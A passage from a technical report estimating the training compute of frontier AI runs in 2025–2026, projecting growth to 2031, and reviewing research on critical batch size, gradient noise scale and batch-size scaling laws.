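| Number of H100s | 200,000 | 100,000–580,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 – 3.7 × 10^27 |
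| Utilization | 40% | 14–50% | 4.4 × 10^26 – 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Run length | 3 months | 2–6 months | 8.4 × 10^26 – 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Peak speed per chip | 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 1 × 10^15 (16-bit) to 2 × 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^26 – 1.3 × 10^27 |

The number of chips matters most, with a nearly sixfold range. The low end is the number Nesov assumes for the largest models of 2025, and the high end is a third of OpenAI's stock of chips. The type of chip also matters. By Epoch AI's figures, 300 megawatts of GB200s would have about 1.8 times the 8-bit speed of 300 megawatts of H100s. Utilization comes second because Beam's chips achieved only 14% of their maximum once lost time is included.

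Setting all four inputs to their lowest values gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and setting them all to their highest gives 9 × 10^27, but both extremes are unlikely. Treating the ranges as independent 90% intervals gives a combined interval of roughly 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27. However, the inputs may not be independent, since a company with fewer chips to spare could train for longer.

Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which allows a rough check of Nesov's 200,000. If OpenAI's stock grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it averaged about 900,000. If half of that went to R&D, and 9.6% of that half to final runs, the final runs used 43,000 chips for a year, or about 170,000 for three months. This is close to Nesov's figure, but it covers all of OpenAI's final runs that year, and the share may have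 changed since 2024.

Nesov also describes a model that such a run might produce, with 1.3 trillion active parameters, 10 trillion total parameters, and 160 trillion training tokens. Nesov calculated the parameters and tokens from the compute, so putting them into 6ND gives back about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and does not confirm the estimate. Nesov started with a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter from Meta's report on its largest Llama 3 model, tripled it to 120 because sparse models are compute-optimal with more tokens per active parameter, and then solved for the model size that would use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

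Any other ratio of tokens to parameters would seem to confirm the estimate just as well. The 240 tokens per parameter that Nesov uses for much sparser models would give 0.95 trillion active parameters and 228 trillion tokens, and 6ND would still equal 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Testing the estimate would require a parameter or token count from another source.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and as of July 2026 it still listed this as the largest known training run. Its estimate for Grok 3, from earlier in 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

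The Grok 4 estimate is fairly uncertain. Epoch AI started from details about Grok 3, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and estimated 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as often vague. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many chip-hours, the chips would have needed to average 57% of their 16-bit peak or 29% of their 8-bit peak. The first figure is above the usual range, so either xAI did part of the training in 8-bit or one of the two estimates is wrong. Epoch AI's figures for cost ($490 million) and electricity (310 gigawatt-hours) follow from the chip-hours, so they aren't further evidence.

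OpenAI has disclosed some details of how it trained GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, it said the model's training run was its largest yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), citing Nvidia's chief executive, adds that these were Grace Blackwell chips. The article refers to 100,000 server racks, but that can't be right. At 72 GPUs per rack, they would hold 7.2 million GPUs, many times OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025.

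A Blackwell GPU of this kind has an 8-bit peak of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Under Nesov's assumptions of 40% utilization and a three-month run, 100,000 of them would perform 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If OpenAI trained in 16-bit at the same utilization, the total would be half that. The reports don't give the run length, so this calculation supports only a rough figure of around 10^27 FLOP.

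Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4's training compute would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, somewhat more than the estimates for 2026 but well within their margin of error.

The fivefold rate is less current than the update suggests. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges in a note that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The best recent evidence is about companies' resources. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar also buys more computing power each year.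 Companies could therefore have kept enlarging their training runs at roughly the old pace, but these figures don't show whether they did.

### When a newer flagship used less compute

Training compute doesn't rise with every new model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques match the results of $200 million of pre-training and $2 million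 of post-training with the old ones.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model because the larger one would have required too many experiments and too much training data while rivals were catching up. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company. The explanation covers only the final training run, and the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits that prediction.

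Ranking the two models' training compute by their benchmark scores would have put them in the wrong order, because GPT-5 did better on many tasks with less compute. The fivefold trend follows the runs with the most compute rather than the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute.

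### Nesov's projections to 2031

Nesov extends the same calculation to later years, with three months of pre-training, 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic throughout:

| Year of model | Power for pre-training | Assumed chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | H100 or Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Nvidia Blackwell | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Nvidia Blackwell | 2 × 10^28 |
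| 2029 | 5 GW | Nvidia Rubin | 8 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | Nvidia Rubin | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | Nvidia Feynman | 2.2 × 10^29 |

For the power figures, Nesov assumes that a leading AI company will have 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 40 GW at the end of 2030. The later values follow SemiAnalysis' forecast of global AI compute. For the models of 2027 to 2029, Nesov allocates to pre-training roughly 30% of the power the company has at the end of the previous year. The speed and power consumption of Feynman, an unreleased Nvidia chip generation, are guesses.

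The near-term figures have some outside support. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Huang also spoke of plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. If those are Blackwell GPUs and Nesov's other assumptions hold, they would perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, in line with the 2027 figure. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. It could in theory perform 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

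Nesov's projections imply that training compute will grow about 3.9-fold per year from 2026 to 2028 and only 2.2-fold per year from 2028 to 2031. If it instead grew fivefold every year from Nesov's 2026 figure, it would reach 4 × 10^30 FLOP in 2031, 18 times Nesov's projection. Epoch AI gives a good reason to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total, and worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Nesov's slower growth after 2028 therefore seems more plausible than continued fivefold growth, unless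 AI itself speeds up the economy enough to pay for much faster construction.

Nesov also assumes that developers will have at most 200 trillion unique tokens for pre-training. The 2031 model would have to train on all of them almost four times, and it would have four times as many active parameters as would be compute-optimal with unlimited data. This limit doesn't change the projected FLOP, but the extra compute would probably improve the model less than it would with fresh data.

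## The critical batch size and what exceeding it costs

Nesov's projections assume developers can keep adding chips to a training run of fixed length. But training steps must run one after another, so the extra chips help only if each step covers more tokens. How far developers can usefully increase the batch size depends on how much a larger batch improves each update.

### Why averaging more examples stops helping

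In the toy model at w = 0, the gradient is −0.5 for each "mat" and +0.5 for each "rug", and the true average is −0.25. A batch is a sample of the text, so its average is an estimate of the true average. A batch of one token gives −0.5 or +0.5, and the sign is wrong a quarter of the time. With 100 tokens the typical error is about 0.04, and with 10,000 it is about 0.004. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

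Increasing the batch from 1 token to 100 makes the direction of the update reliable. Increasing it from 100 to 10,000 hardly changes the update, because the 100-token estimate of −0.25, give or take 0.04, was already accurate enough. The computer could instead have used those 10,000 tokens for 100 updates of 100 tokens each, with each update starting from a better value of w than the last.

### The gradient noise scale

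McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, made this intuition precise by working out how much a single update can lower the loss. For a model with one parameter, let g be the true gradient, σ² the variance of the gradient from token to token, and h the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the parameter moves. If the learning rate is ε, the expected change in the loss is approximately:

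−εg² + ½ε²h(g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse and a larger batch reduces. With the best possible learning rate for the batch size, the loss falls by:

(g²/2h) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = σ²/g²

B_noise is the gradient noise scale, and g²/2h is the improvement from a step with a perfectly accurate gradient. A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of that improvement, a batch equal to it 50%, and a batch ten times as large 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the progress per step by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

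In the toy model at w = 0, the variance is 0.1875 and the gradient is −0.25, so the noise scale is 3 tokens. The variance stays the same throughout training, but the gradient shrinks as w approaches its best value. When the probability of "mat" reaches 70%, the gradient is −0.05 and the noise scale is 75 tokens. At 74%, the noise scale is 1,875 tokens. In larger models too, the gradients of individual tokens increasingly cancel out as the loss falls, so it takes more tokens to measure the small average that remains.

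With many parameters, the noise scale becomes tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). Here G is the list of gradients for all parameters, Σ describes how they vary from token to token, H contains the curvatures, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Calculating H for a large model takes too much compute, so McCandlish et al. mostly used a simpler version, tr(Σ)/|G|², which is the sum of the variances divided by the squared length of the gradient. It equals the full noise scale if the curvature is the same in every direction. Developers can estimate it with almost no extra compute by comparing the length of the gradient on each chip with the length of the average across chips.

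### Trading tokens for steps

By the formula above, one step with a perfect gradient makes as much progress as 1 + B_noise/B steps with batch size B. If a run would take S_min perfect steps to reach a given loss, it takes this many real ones:

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

B_crit, the critical batch size, is the noise scale averaged over the run. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the number of tokens:

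D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit), where D_min = S_min × B_crit

D_min is the number of tokens the run would need with very small batches. For a given model, training compute is proportional to tokens, so a large batch increases the FLOP needed by the same factor as it increases the tokens needed.

The last two columns of this table apply the formulas to an imaginary run with a D_min of 10 trillion tokens and a critical batch size of 20 million:

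| B/B_crit | Tokens relative to minimum | Steps relative to minimum | Tokens in example | Steps in example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 12 trillion | 3,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 50 trillion | 625,000 |

At the critical batch size (B_crit), a run takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. The tradeoff between the two changes gradually, with no abrupt shift at that point. Raising the batch size from 0.2 to 1 times B_crit cuts steps by two thirds and takes 67% more tokens, while raising it from 1 to 4 times B_crit cuts steps by only 37% and takes 150% more tokens.

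The derivation covers only a single training step and assumes an ideal learning rate, so it needed testing on full training runs. McCandlish and colleagues trained models at many batch sizes, choosing the best learning rate for each, and found that the trade-off formula fitted most of the results well. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size less accurately. For an LSTM, an older type of language model, the noise scale averaged 150,000 tokens, while the measured critical batch size was 100,000. The noise scale was eight times the measured value for a network that recognises house numbers, and one-twentieth of it for another that compresses the same images.

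For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm, and recorded how many steps each needed to reach a target error. In every case, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, then helped less and less, and finally made no difference. The trade-off formula predicts the same pattern, which they found without relying on a theory.

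The batch size beyond which larger batches stopped helping varied widely. *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* (Shallue and Dahl, 2019) gives the example of two image-recognition networks, each trained on its own dataset. The smaller network gained nothing from batches above 1,024 images, while the larger network was still gaining at 65,536. The training algorithm mattered too. Adding momentum, which combines each gradient with a running average of earlier ones, made no difference at small batch sizes but let larger batches stay efficient.

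Some earlier researchers had concluded that large batches produce worse models. Shallue and colleagues traced much of the disagreement over this to how those researchers had set up their experiments. If every run makes the same number of passes through the data, a larger batch means fewer updates, and the model can end up undertrained. When Shallue's team tuned the settings separately for each batch size and trained until each run reached the target, they found no evidence that large batches lower quality; the drawback of a large batch is the extra compute it requires.

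### The price of a deadline

Each step takes some minimum time, so a deadline limits the number of steps. Suppose there is time for k times the minimum number, so that S = k × S_min. Then 1 + B_crit/B = k, and the batch size has to be B_crit/(k − 1). Putting that into the formula for tokens gives:

D = D_min × k/(k − 1)

A run with time for k times the minimum number of steps needs k/(k − 1) times the minimum training compute. That is 1.2 times the minimum when k is 6, 2 times when k is 2, and 11 times when k is 1.1. If k is 1 or less, the run can't finish on time with any number of chips.

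In the example from the table, S_min is 500,000 steps. If each step takes four seconds, a three-month deadline allows about 3.9 times that many steps and raises the compute about a third above its minimum. A one-month deadline would raise the compute to about 4.2 times its minimum.

Developers have to choose the batch size without knowing the critical batch size exactly. Suppose a developer believes the critical batch size is 20 million tokens, sets the batch size to match, and plans for 20 trillion training tokens, which is twice D_min. If the critical batch size is actually a third of the developer's estimate, B/B_crit is 3 and the run needs four times D_min, or 40 trillion tokens, which takes twice the planned compute.

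The number of steps also doubles, from 1 million to 2 million. Adding chips and raising the batch size further can't keep the run on its original schedule, because the smaller critical batch size raises S_min to 1.5 million steps and the schedule allows only 1 million. The developer has to finish late or accept a worse model.

Underestimating the critical batch size takes less compute than overestimating it. If the critical batch size is three times what the developer believed, the run needs only 1.33 times D_min, a third less than planned. The developer loses nothing relative to the plan, but could have finished sooner with a larger batch.

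### Optimal and critical batch sizes

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed model size and number of tokens. Very small batches do worse in practice, although under the trade-off formula smaller batches always use tokens more efficiently, which would make the optimum a single token.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained a model with 610 million parameters on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes. The loss was lowest, at 2.563, with batches of 252 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. It was 2.579 with 63 sequences and 2.637 with 2,016 sequences. The researchers don't know why the smallest batches did worse, but suspect that some other settings needed retuning.

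Their fitted formula for the critical batch size gives about 2,100 sequences for this amount of data, more than eight times the optimal batch size. According to the trade-off formula, moving from the optimal to the critical batch size would cut the number of steps almost fivefold and take about 1.8 times as many tokens. Anyone who treated the optimal batch size as an upper limit would therefore greatly underestimate how fast a run could finish.

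The optimal batch size can also be hard to find because the loss is nearly flat around it. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best achievable loss varied by only 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 up to 2 million. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law that allows for both a critical batch size and an optimal batch size above one.

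### Different thresholds for "critical"

Researchers use "critical batch size" for different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than at the optimal batch size, rather than twice the minimum number. In the trade-off formula, 1 + B/B_crit equals 1.2 when B is a fifth of B_crit, so Bergsma and colleagues multiply Zhang's figures by five to compare them with their own.

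The factor of five is approximate because Zhang's team measured the 20% relative to a batch of 256 sequences, which already uses slightly more tokens than the theoretical minimum. In their formula, the threshold is a fifth of B_crit plus 1.2 times 256. For their smallest model (85 million parameters), the fitted threshold is about 750 sequences. Multiplying by five gives 3,750, but solving the formula for B_crit gives about 2,200. The gap falls below 10% of B_crit only when the threshold exceeds about 3,400 sequences.

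Other researchers plot steps against batch size and look for the bend in the curve. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) criticises this method because a curve can have several bends, none of them a critical batch size. Two published figures can easily seem to disagree fivefold when they don't, if they are compared without checking their definitions. By the deadline formula, an error that large is enough to make a feasible schedule look impossible.

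### Testing the noise scale on language models

The argument for the noise scale assumes plain gradient descent, in which every parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's movement by the typical size of its recent gradients. The simple noise scale also assumes that the curvature of the loss is the same in every direction.

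Unequal curvature alone can cause large errors in the simple noise scale. Suppose a model has two parameters whose gradients both have a variance of 1. One has a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, and the other has a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 100. The simple noise scale is about 2, while the full formula gives about 50. The simple version understates the second parameter's importance because that parameter's gradient is small.

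Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested the noise scale on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They measured the critical batch size by what they call branched training:

1. Take a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through a training run.
2. Start several branches from it with different batch sizes. If the batch is k times larger, multiply the learning rate by √k, the usual rule for Adam.
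3. Train each branch on 2 billion tokens and compare the losses.
4. Pick the largest batch size that does about as well as all the smaller ones, within a tolerance of 0.01.

They did this at checkpoints throughout the training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For both, the critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend.

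The plateau is less certain than the failure of the noise scale. At a batch size of 4,096 documents, a branch makes only about 120 updates in 2 billion tokens, and it needs some of them to recover from the change in batch size. Merrill's team acknowledge that longer branches might give higher estimates. The tolerance is also loose late in training. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model that has already seen 300 billion tokens lowers its loss by only about 0.0003 over the next 2 billion, so a branch could waste most of its tokens and still pass. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed multiple of D_min, such as 2 or 1.2.

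Full training runs confirm that the noise scale was far too low an estimate of the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model twice on 658 billion tokens, once with batches of 1,024 documents and once with batches of 4,096. The final loss was only 0.002 higher with the larger batches. If the critical batch size had been only a few dozen documents, the run with larger batches would have needed almost four times as many tokens to reach the same loss as the other run.

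It is still unclear why the noise scale failed. Adam can't be the whole explanation, because McCandlish's team also used Adam for the LSTM, where the noise scale was roughly right. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) derives noise scales for other kinds of optimizer. Forecasters should treat batch-size limits based on the simple noise scale as conservative, at least for models like OLMo. OpenAI's GPT-3 report refers to the noise scale, so the problem affects more than academic estimates.

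### Whether the trade-off formula still holds

The trade-off formula can hold even if the noise scale is a poor way to find B_crit, because researchers can fit B_crit directly to the results of training runs. Bergsma and colleagues did this for modern language models trained with AdamW, as part of a study of around 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. The formula fitted well except at very small batch sizes, which matter little for the speed of frontier runs.

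In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the formula does not hold for a popular learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls at the end. They found that, during the constant phase, smaller batches needed fewer tokens to reach a fairly high loss, but larger batches needed fewer to reach a low one. Under the formula, smaller batches should need fewer tokens to reach any given loss.

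However, Zhou's team used the same learning rate for every batch size from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. A learning rate that suits a large batch can be too high for a small one, because the small batch's noisier updates then keep the parameters from settling. McCandlish's team avoided this problem by choosing the best learning rate for each batch size. Developers also lower the learning rate at the end of a run, which removes much of the noise, but Zhou's team compared batch sizes only before that phase. Their result is a good reason not to apply the formula to losses in the middle of a run, but it is weak evidence about well-tuned runs that have finished.

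The optimizer also affects how much extra compute large batches require. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage persists or grows at larger batch sizes. A critical batch size measured with AdamW may therefore be too low for developers who have switched to Muon.

### Raising the batch size during training

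If the critical batch size starts near zero and grows, any constant batch size is too large at the beginning or smaller than necessary later on. Merrill and colleagues therefore tried batch size warmup. They trained the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling the number after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. They then trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. The comparison runs used constant batch sizes:

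| Batch size (documents) | Approximate steps | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 157,000 | 0% | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 39,000 | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

The warmup run took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower training loss, but the small-batch run did best on the question-answering tasks. Merrill cautions in *Revisiting critical batch size for large-batch OLMo pretraining* (2025) that small differences between single runs don't support strong conclusions about which method is better.

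The 43% reduction in steps is also not all due to the warmup, since a larger constant batch would save steps too. A constant batch of about 1,800 documents would have taken as many steps as the warmup run, but Merrill's team didn't train a model that way. The best evidence for warmup is that it gave a lower training loss than constant batches of either 1,024 or 4,096 documents, although the differences are small.

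McCandlish's theory predicts only a modest benefit from varying the batch size during training. The best schedule keeps the batch size proportional to the square root of the noise scale, which should have improved the trade-off by about 4% for the network that recognises house numbers. The measured gains were sometimes larger, possibly because changing the batch size also changed the learning rate.

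Later experiments have found larger gains. *Seesaw* (2025) describes a schedule that raises the batch size at set points in training and lowers the learning rate less than usual. It shortened the sequential part of training by about 36% without hurting performance, as long as the batch size started at or below the critical value. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), a run that increased its batch size from 490,000 to 7.8 million tokens used about a quarter as many tokens as a run that stayed at 7.8 million throughout, and reached nearly the same loss. The larger batches came late in the run, when progress had slowed, and had much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

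Developers of large models already raise the batch size during training. *LIBRA* (2026) lists several of their schedules. Meta went from 4 million to 16 million tokens for Llama 3, DeepSeek from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences for DeepSeek-V3, and MiniMax from 16 million to 128 million tokens for MiniMax-01. MiniMax's final batch size was almost eight times the plateau that Merrill's team found for OLMo. Either that plateau is too low a limit for larger runs, or MiniMax wasted some compute to finish sooner.

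## How fast the critical batch size grows with training compute

MiniMax's final batch size of 128 million tokens was more than 40 times the largest DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Whether developers can keep raising the batch size like this depends on how quickly the critical batch size grows as training runs get larger. Measuring the critical batch size means training the same model several times with different batch sizes, which is practical only for small models. Forecasters therefore have to extrapolate to larger ones, and the available formulas differ even on whether the growth depends on the loss, the training compute or the number of tokens.

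### Growth with falling loss

Kaplan and colleagues proposed an influential early law in 2020. They measured the critical batch size of small language models at many values of the loss, L, and fitted a power law:

B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens

Under this law, the critical batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. Model size affects it only because larger models reach lower losses.

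The formula caps the critical batch size, because the loss can't fall below the floor set by the unpredictability of text. With the floor of 1.8172 from the corrected Chinchilla formula, the critical batch size could never exceed about 12 million tokens. Such a cap is implausible, because the toy model's noise scale grows without limit as the loss approaches 0.562.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph avoid the ceiling by using only the reducible loss, the part above the floor. This loss equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Finding a useful update requires enough text to detect that the model's probabilities are wrong, and the number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to the divergence. They therefore conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss.

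The conjecture works well in the toy model:

| Probability of "mat" | Reducible loss | Noise scale (tokens) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.131 | 3 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 0.0062 | 75 | 0.46 |
| 74% | 0.00026 | 1,875 | 0.49 |

The noise scale rises more than 600-fold while the product hardly changes.

In compute-optimal training, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−1/6), so the conjecture implies that the critical batch size grows as C^(1/6). The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of 0.156 for Chinchilla and 0.043 for the model in Nesov's 2026 estimate, treated as dense. That is a 3.6-fold drop for about 2,200 times the compute, which fits the C^(−1/6) scaling because the sixth root of 2,200 is 3.6.

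Unlike the toy model, a real model with limited parameters would keep some reducible loss however long it trained. As it approaches its minimum loss, its average gradient shrinks towards zero and the noise scale grows, even though the reducible loss barely changes.

### Growth with training tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested whether model size or the amount of training data drives the growth in critical batch size. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens, and recorded how many steps each run needed to reach a target loss. They couldn't know that number in advance, so they couldn't schedule a final drop in the learning rate. Instead, they kept it constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, which smooths out much of the noise.

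When they increased parameters and tokens together, the critical batch size rose. They then varied one at a time, each over a 14-fold range. The last column comes from their fitted formulas:

| What they varied | What they held fixed | Change in target loss | Growth in critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 85 million to 1.2 billion | 3.07 billion tokens | 3.37 to 3.06 | 1.3-fold |
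| Tokens, 1.7 billion to 25 billion | 302 million parameters | 3.27 to 2.94 | 3.5-fold |

The loss fell by about the same amount in both cases, so a law based only on loss would predict similar growth in the critical batch size. If the loss floor for this dataset is near 1.8, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's conjecture predicts growth of about 1.25-fold in the first row and 1.3-fold in the second. The conjecture is accurate for the effect of model size but greatly underestimates the effect of data.

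For the model with 302 million parameters, Zhang's team fitted a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47, using their threshold of 20% extra tokens. Their table of forecasts matches this formula only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch size is in sequences of 512 tokens. Measuring both in tokens would make the batch size about 30% larger.

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation for each half of the result. As a network gets wider, its training curve approaches a limit, so beyond some width, adding parameters should no longer change the critical batch size. For the effect of data, the paper analyses linear regression, where the final error for a given number of examples depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio. Doubling the learning rate and batch size together halves the number of steps and leaves the error about the same, until the learning rate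 reaches its highest stable value. Longer runs do best with a lower ratio of learning rate to batch size, so they can use larger batches before the learning rate reaches that value.

In the theory's main case, the critical batch size grows as D^(1−a/b), where D is the amount of training data, a describes how quickly the variance of the input features declines from the largest to the smallest, and b describes how quickly their contribution to the answer declines. With a = 1.5 and b = 2.5, the exponent is 0.4. Other values give other exponents, so the theory supports growth with data but doesn't predict how fast that growth is.

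Bergsma and colleagues reached a similar law by another route. For each batch size, they trained models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve of loss against tokens. They used the curves to estimate how many tokens each batch size would need to reach a given loss, and then fitted the trade-off formula to those estimates. Repeating this for several models and losses gave:

B_crit = 0.0471 × D_min^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens

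The two exponents, 0.47 and 0.462, are very close, although the teams used different datasets, text lengths and learning-rate schedules. In compute-optimal training, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so under both laws the critical batch size grows as about C^0.23. Doubling it would then take about 20 times the compute, compared with 64 times under C^(1/6).

Model size may still affect the critical batch size somewhat. In Bergsma's data, the smallest model had critical batch sizes below the trend when trained on very many tokens per parameter. This helps explain why the exponent rises to between 0.49 and 0.53 when the fit includes all the runs.

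### Laws for the optimal batch size

Expectations of faster growth usually rest on DeepSeek's formula. In a 2024 report on an early DeepSeek model, Bi and colleagues fitted a batch size of 0.292 × C^0.3271 tokens, which doubles when compute increases about eightfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this exponent as their higher alternative to 1/6. They note that many of DeepSeek's models were trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The formula also describes the optimal batch size, not the critical one.

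A formula based only on compute predicts the same batch size for a large model trained on few tokens and a small model trained on many, if both use the same compute. Bergsma and colleagues found that the optimal batch size follows compute only if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. A formula based on tokens fit their data much better, with an optimal batch size of 0.0306 × D^0.383 sequences, where D is the number of training tokens. For a range of modern model sizes, DeepSeek's formula gives values between their optimal and critical batch sizes, so it seems to overestimate the optimal batch size and underestimate the critical one.

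Li and colleagues (2025) used nearly a million GPU-hours to fit another law for the optimal batch size, 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* reanalyses their runs with a formula for the loss that treats batch size and steps separately:

L = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ

For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch reduces the term with B but leaves fewer steps, which increases the term with S. The optimal batch size balances these effects and is proportional to D^(γ/(β+γ)). The fit gives 0.667 × D^0.566, almost the same as Li's law. Two batch sizes for each combination of model and dataset were enough to recover this result, which cut the number of required runs to 28%.

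The formula also reproduces the finding that the critical batch size depends mainly on data. Its fitted exponents imply that a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens at about 12 times the optimal batch size. That multiple is only a rough guide, because the formula predicts losses poorly away from the optimum. Its fitted irreducible loss is also near zero, which can't be right for real text.

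Zhou and colleagues studied how the optimal batch size changes during a training run with a constant learning rate. A noisy update can overshoot and raise the loss, so the loss keeps falling only if the batch size exceeds roughly half the learning rate times the noise scale. This minimum rises with the noise scale. In five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters, both the minimum and the optimal batch size increased as the loss fell.

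In a further test on larger models, increasing the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens in stages gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores than a constant 4 million. But the rising schedule takes about 12% more steps over 500 billion tokens, so the extra updates may account for some of the improvement. Reducing weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, nearly eliminated the advantage. These experiments support the idea that the critical batch size grows during training, but they don't give a law for extrapolating to larger runs.

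### A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and 160 trillion tokens, shows how much the choice of formula matters. The last column converts each result, where possible, to the critical batch size:

| Formula | What it describes | Published formula gives | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, C^(1/6) | Critical batch size | 17 million | 17 million |
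| Zhang and colleagues | Threshold of 20% extra tokens | 84 million | 420 million |
| DeepSeek | Optimal batch size | 216 million | No fixed conversion |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Critical batch size | 352 million | 352 million |

If we read every quantity in Zhang's formula as tokens, it gives 109 million instead of 84 million, or about 540 million after conversion. Either way, the result is below DeepSeek's before conversion and well above it afterwards.

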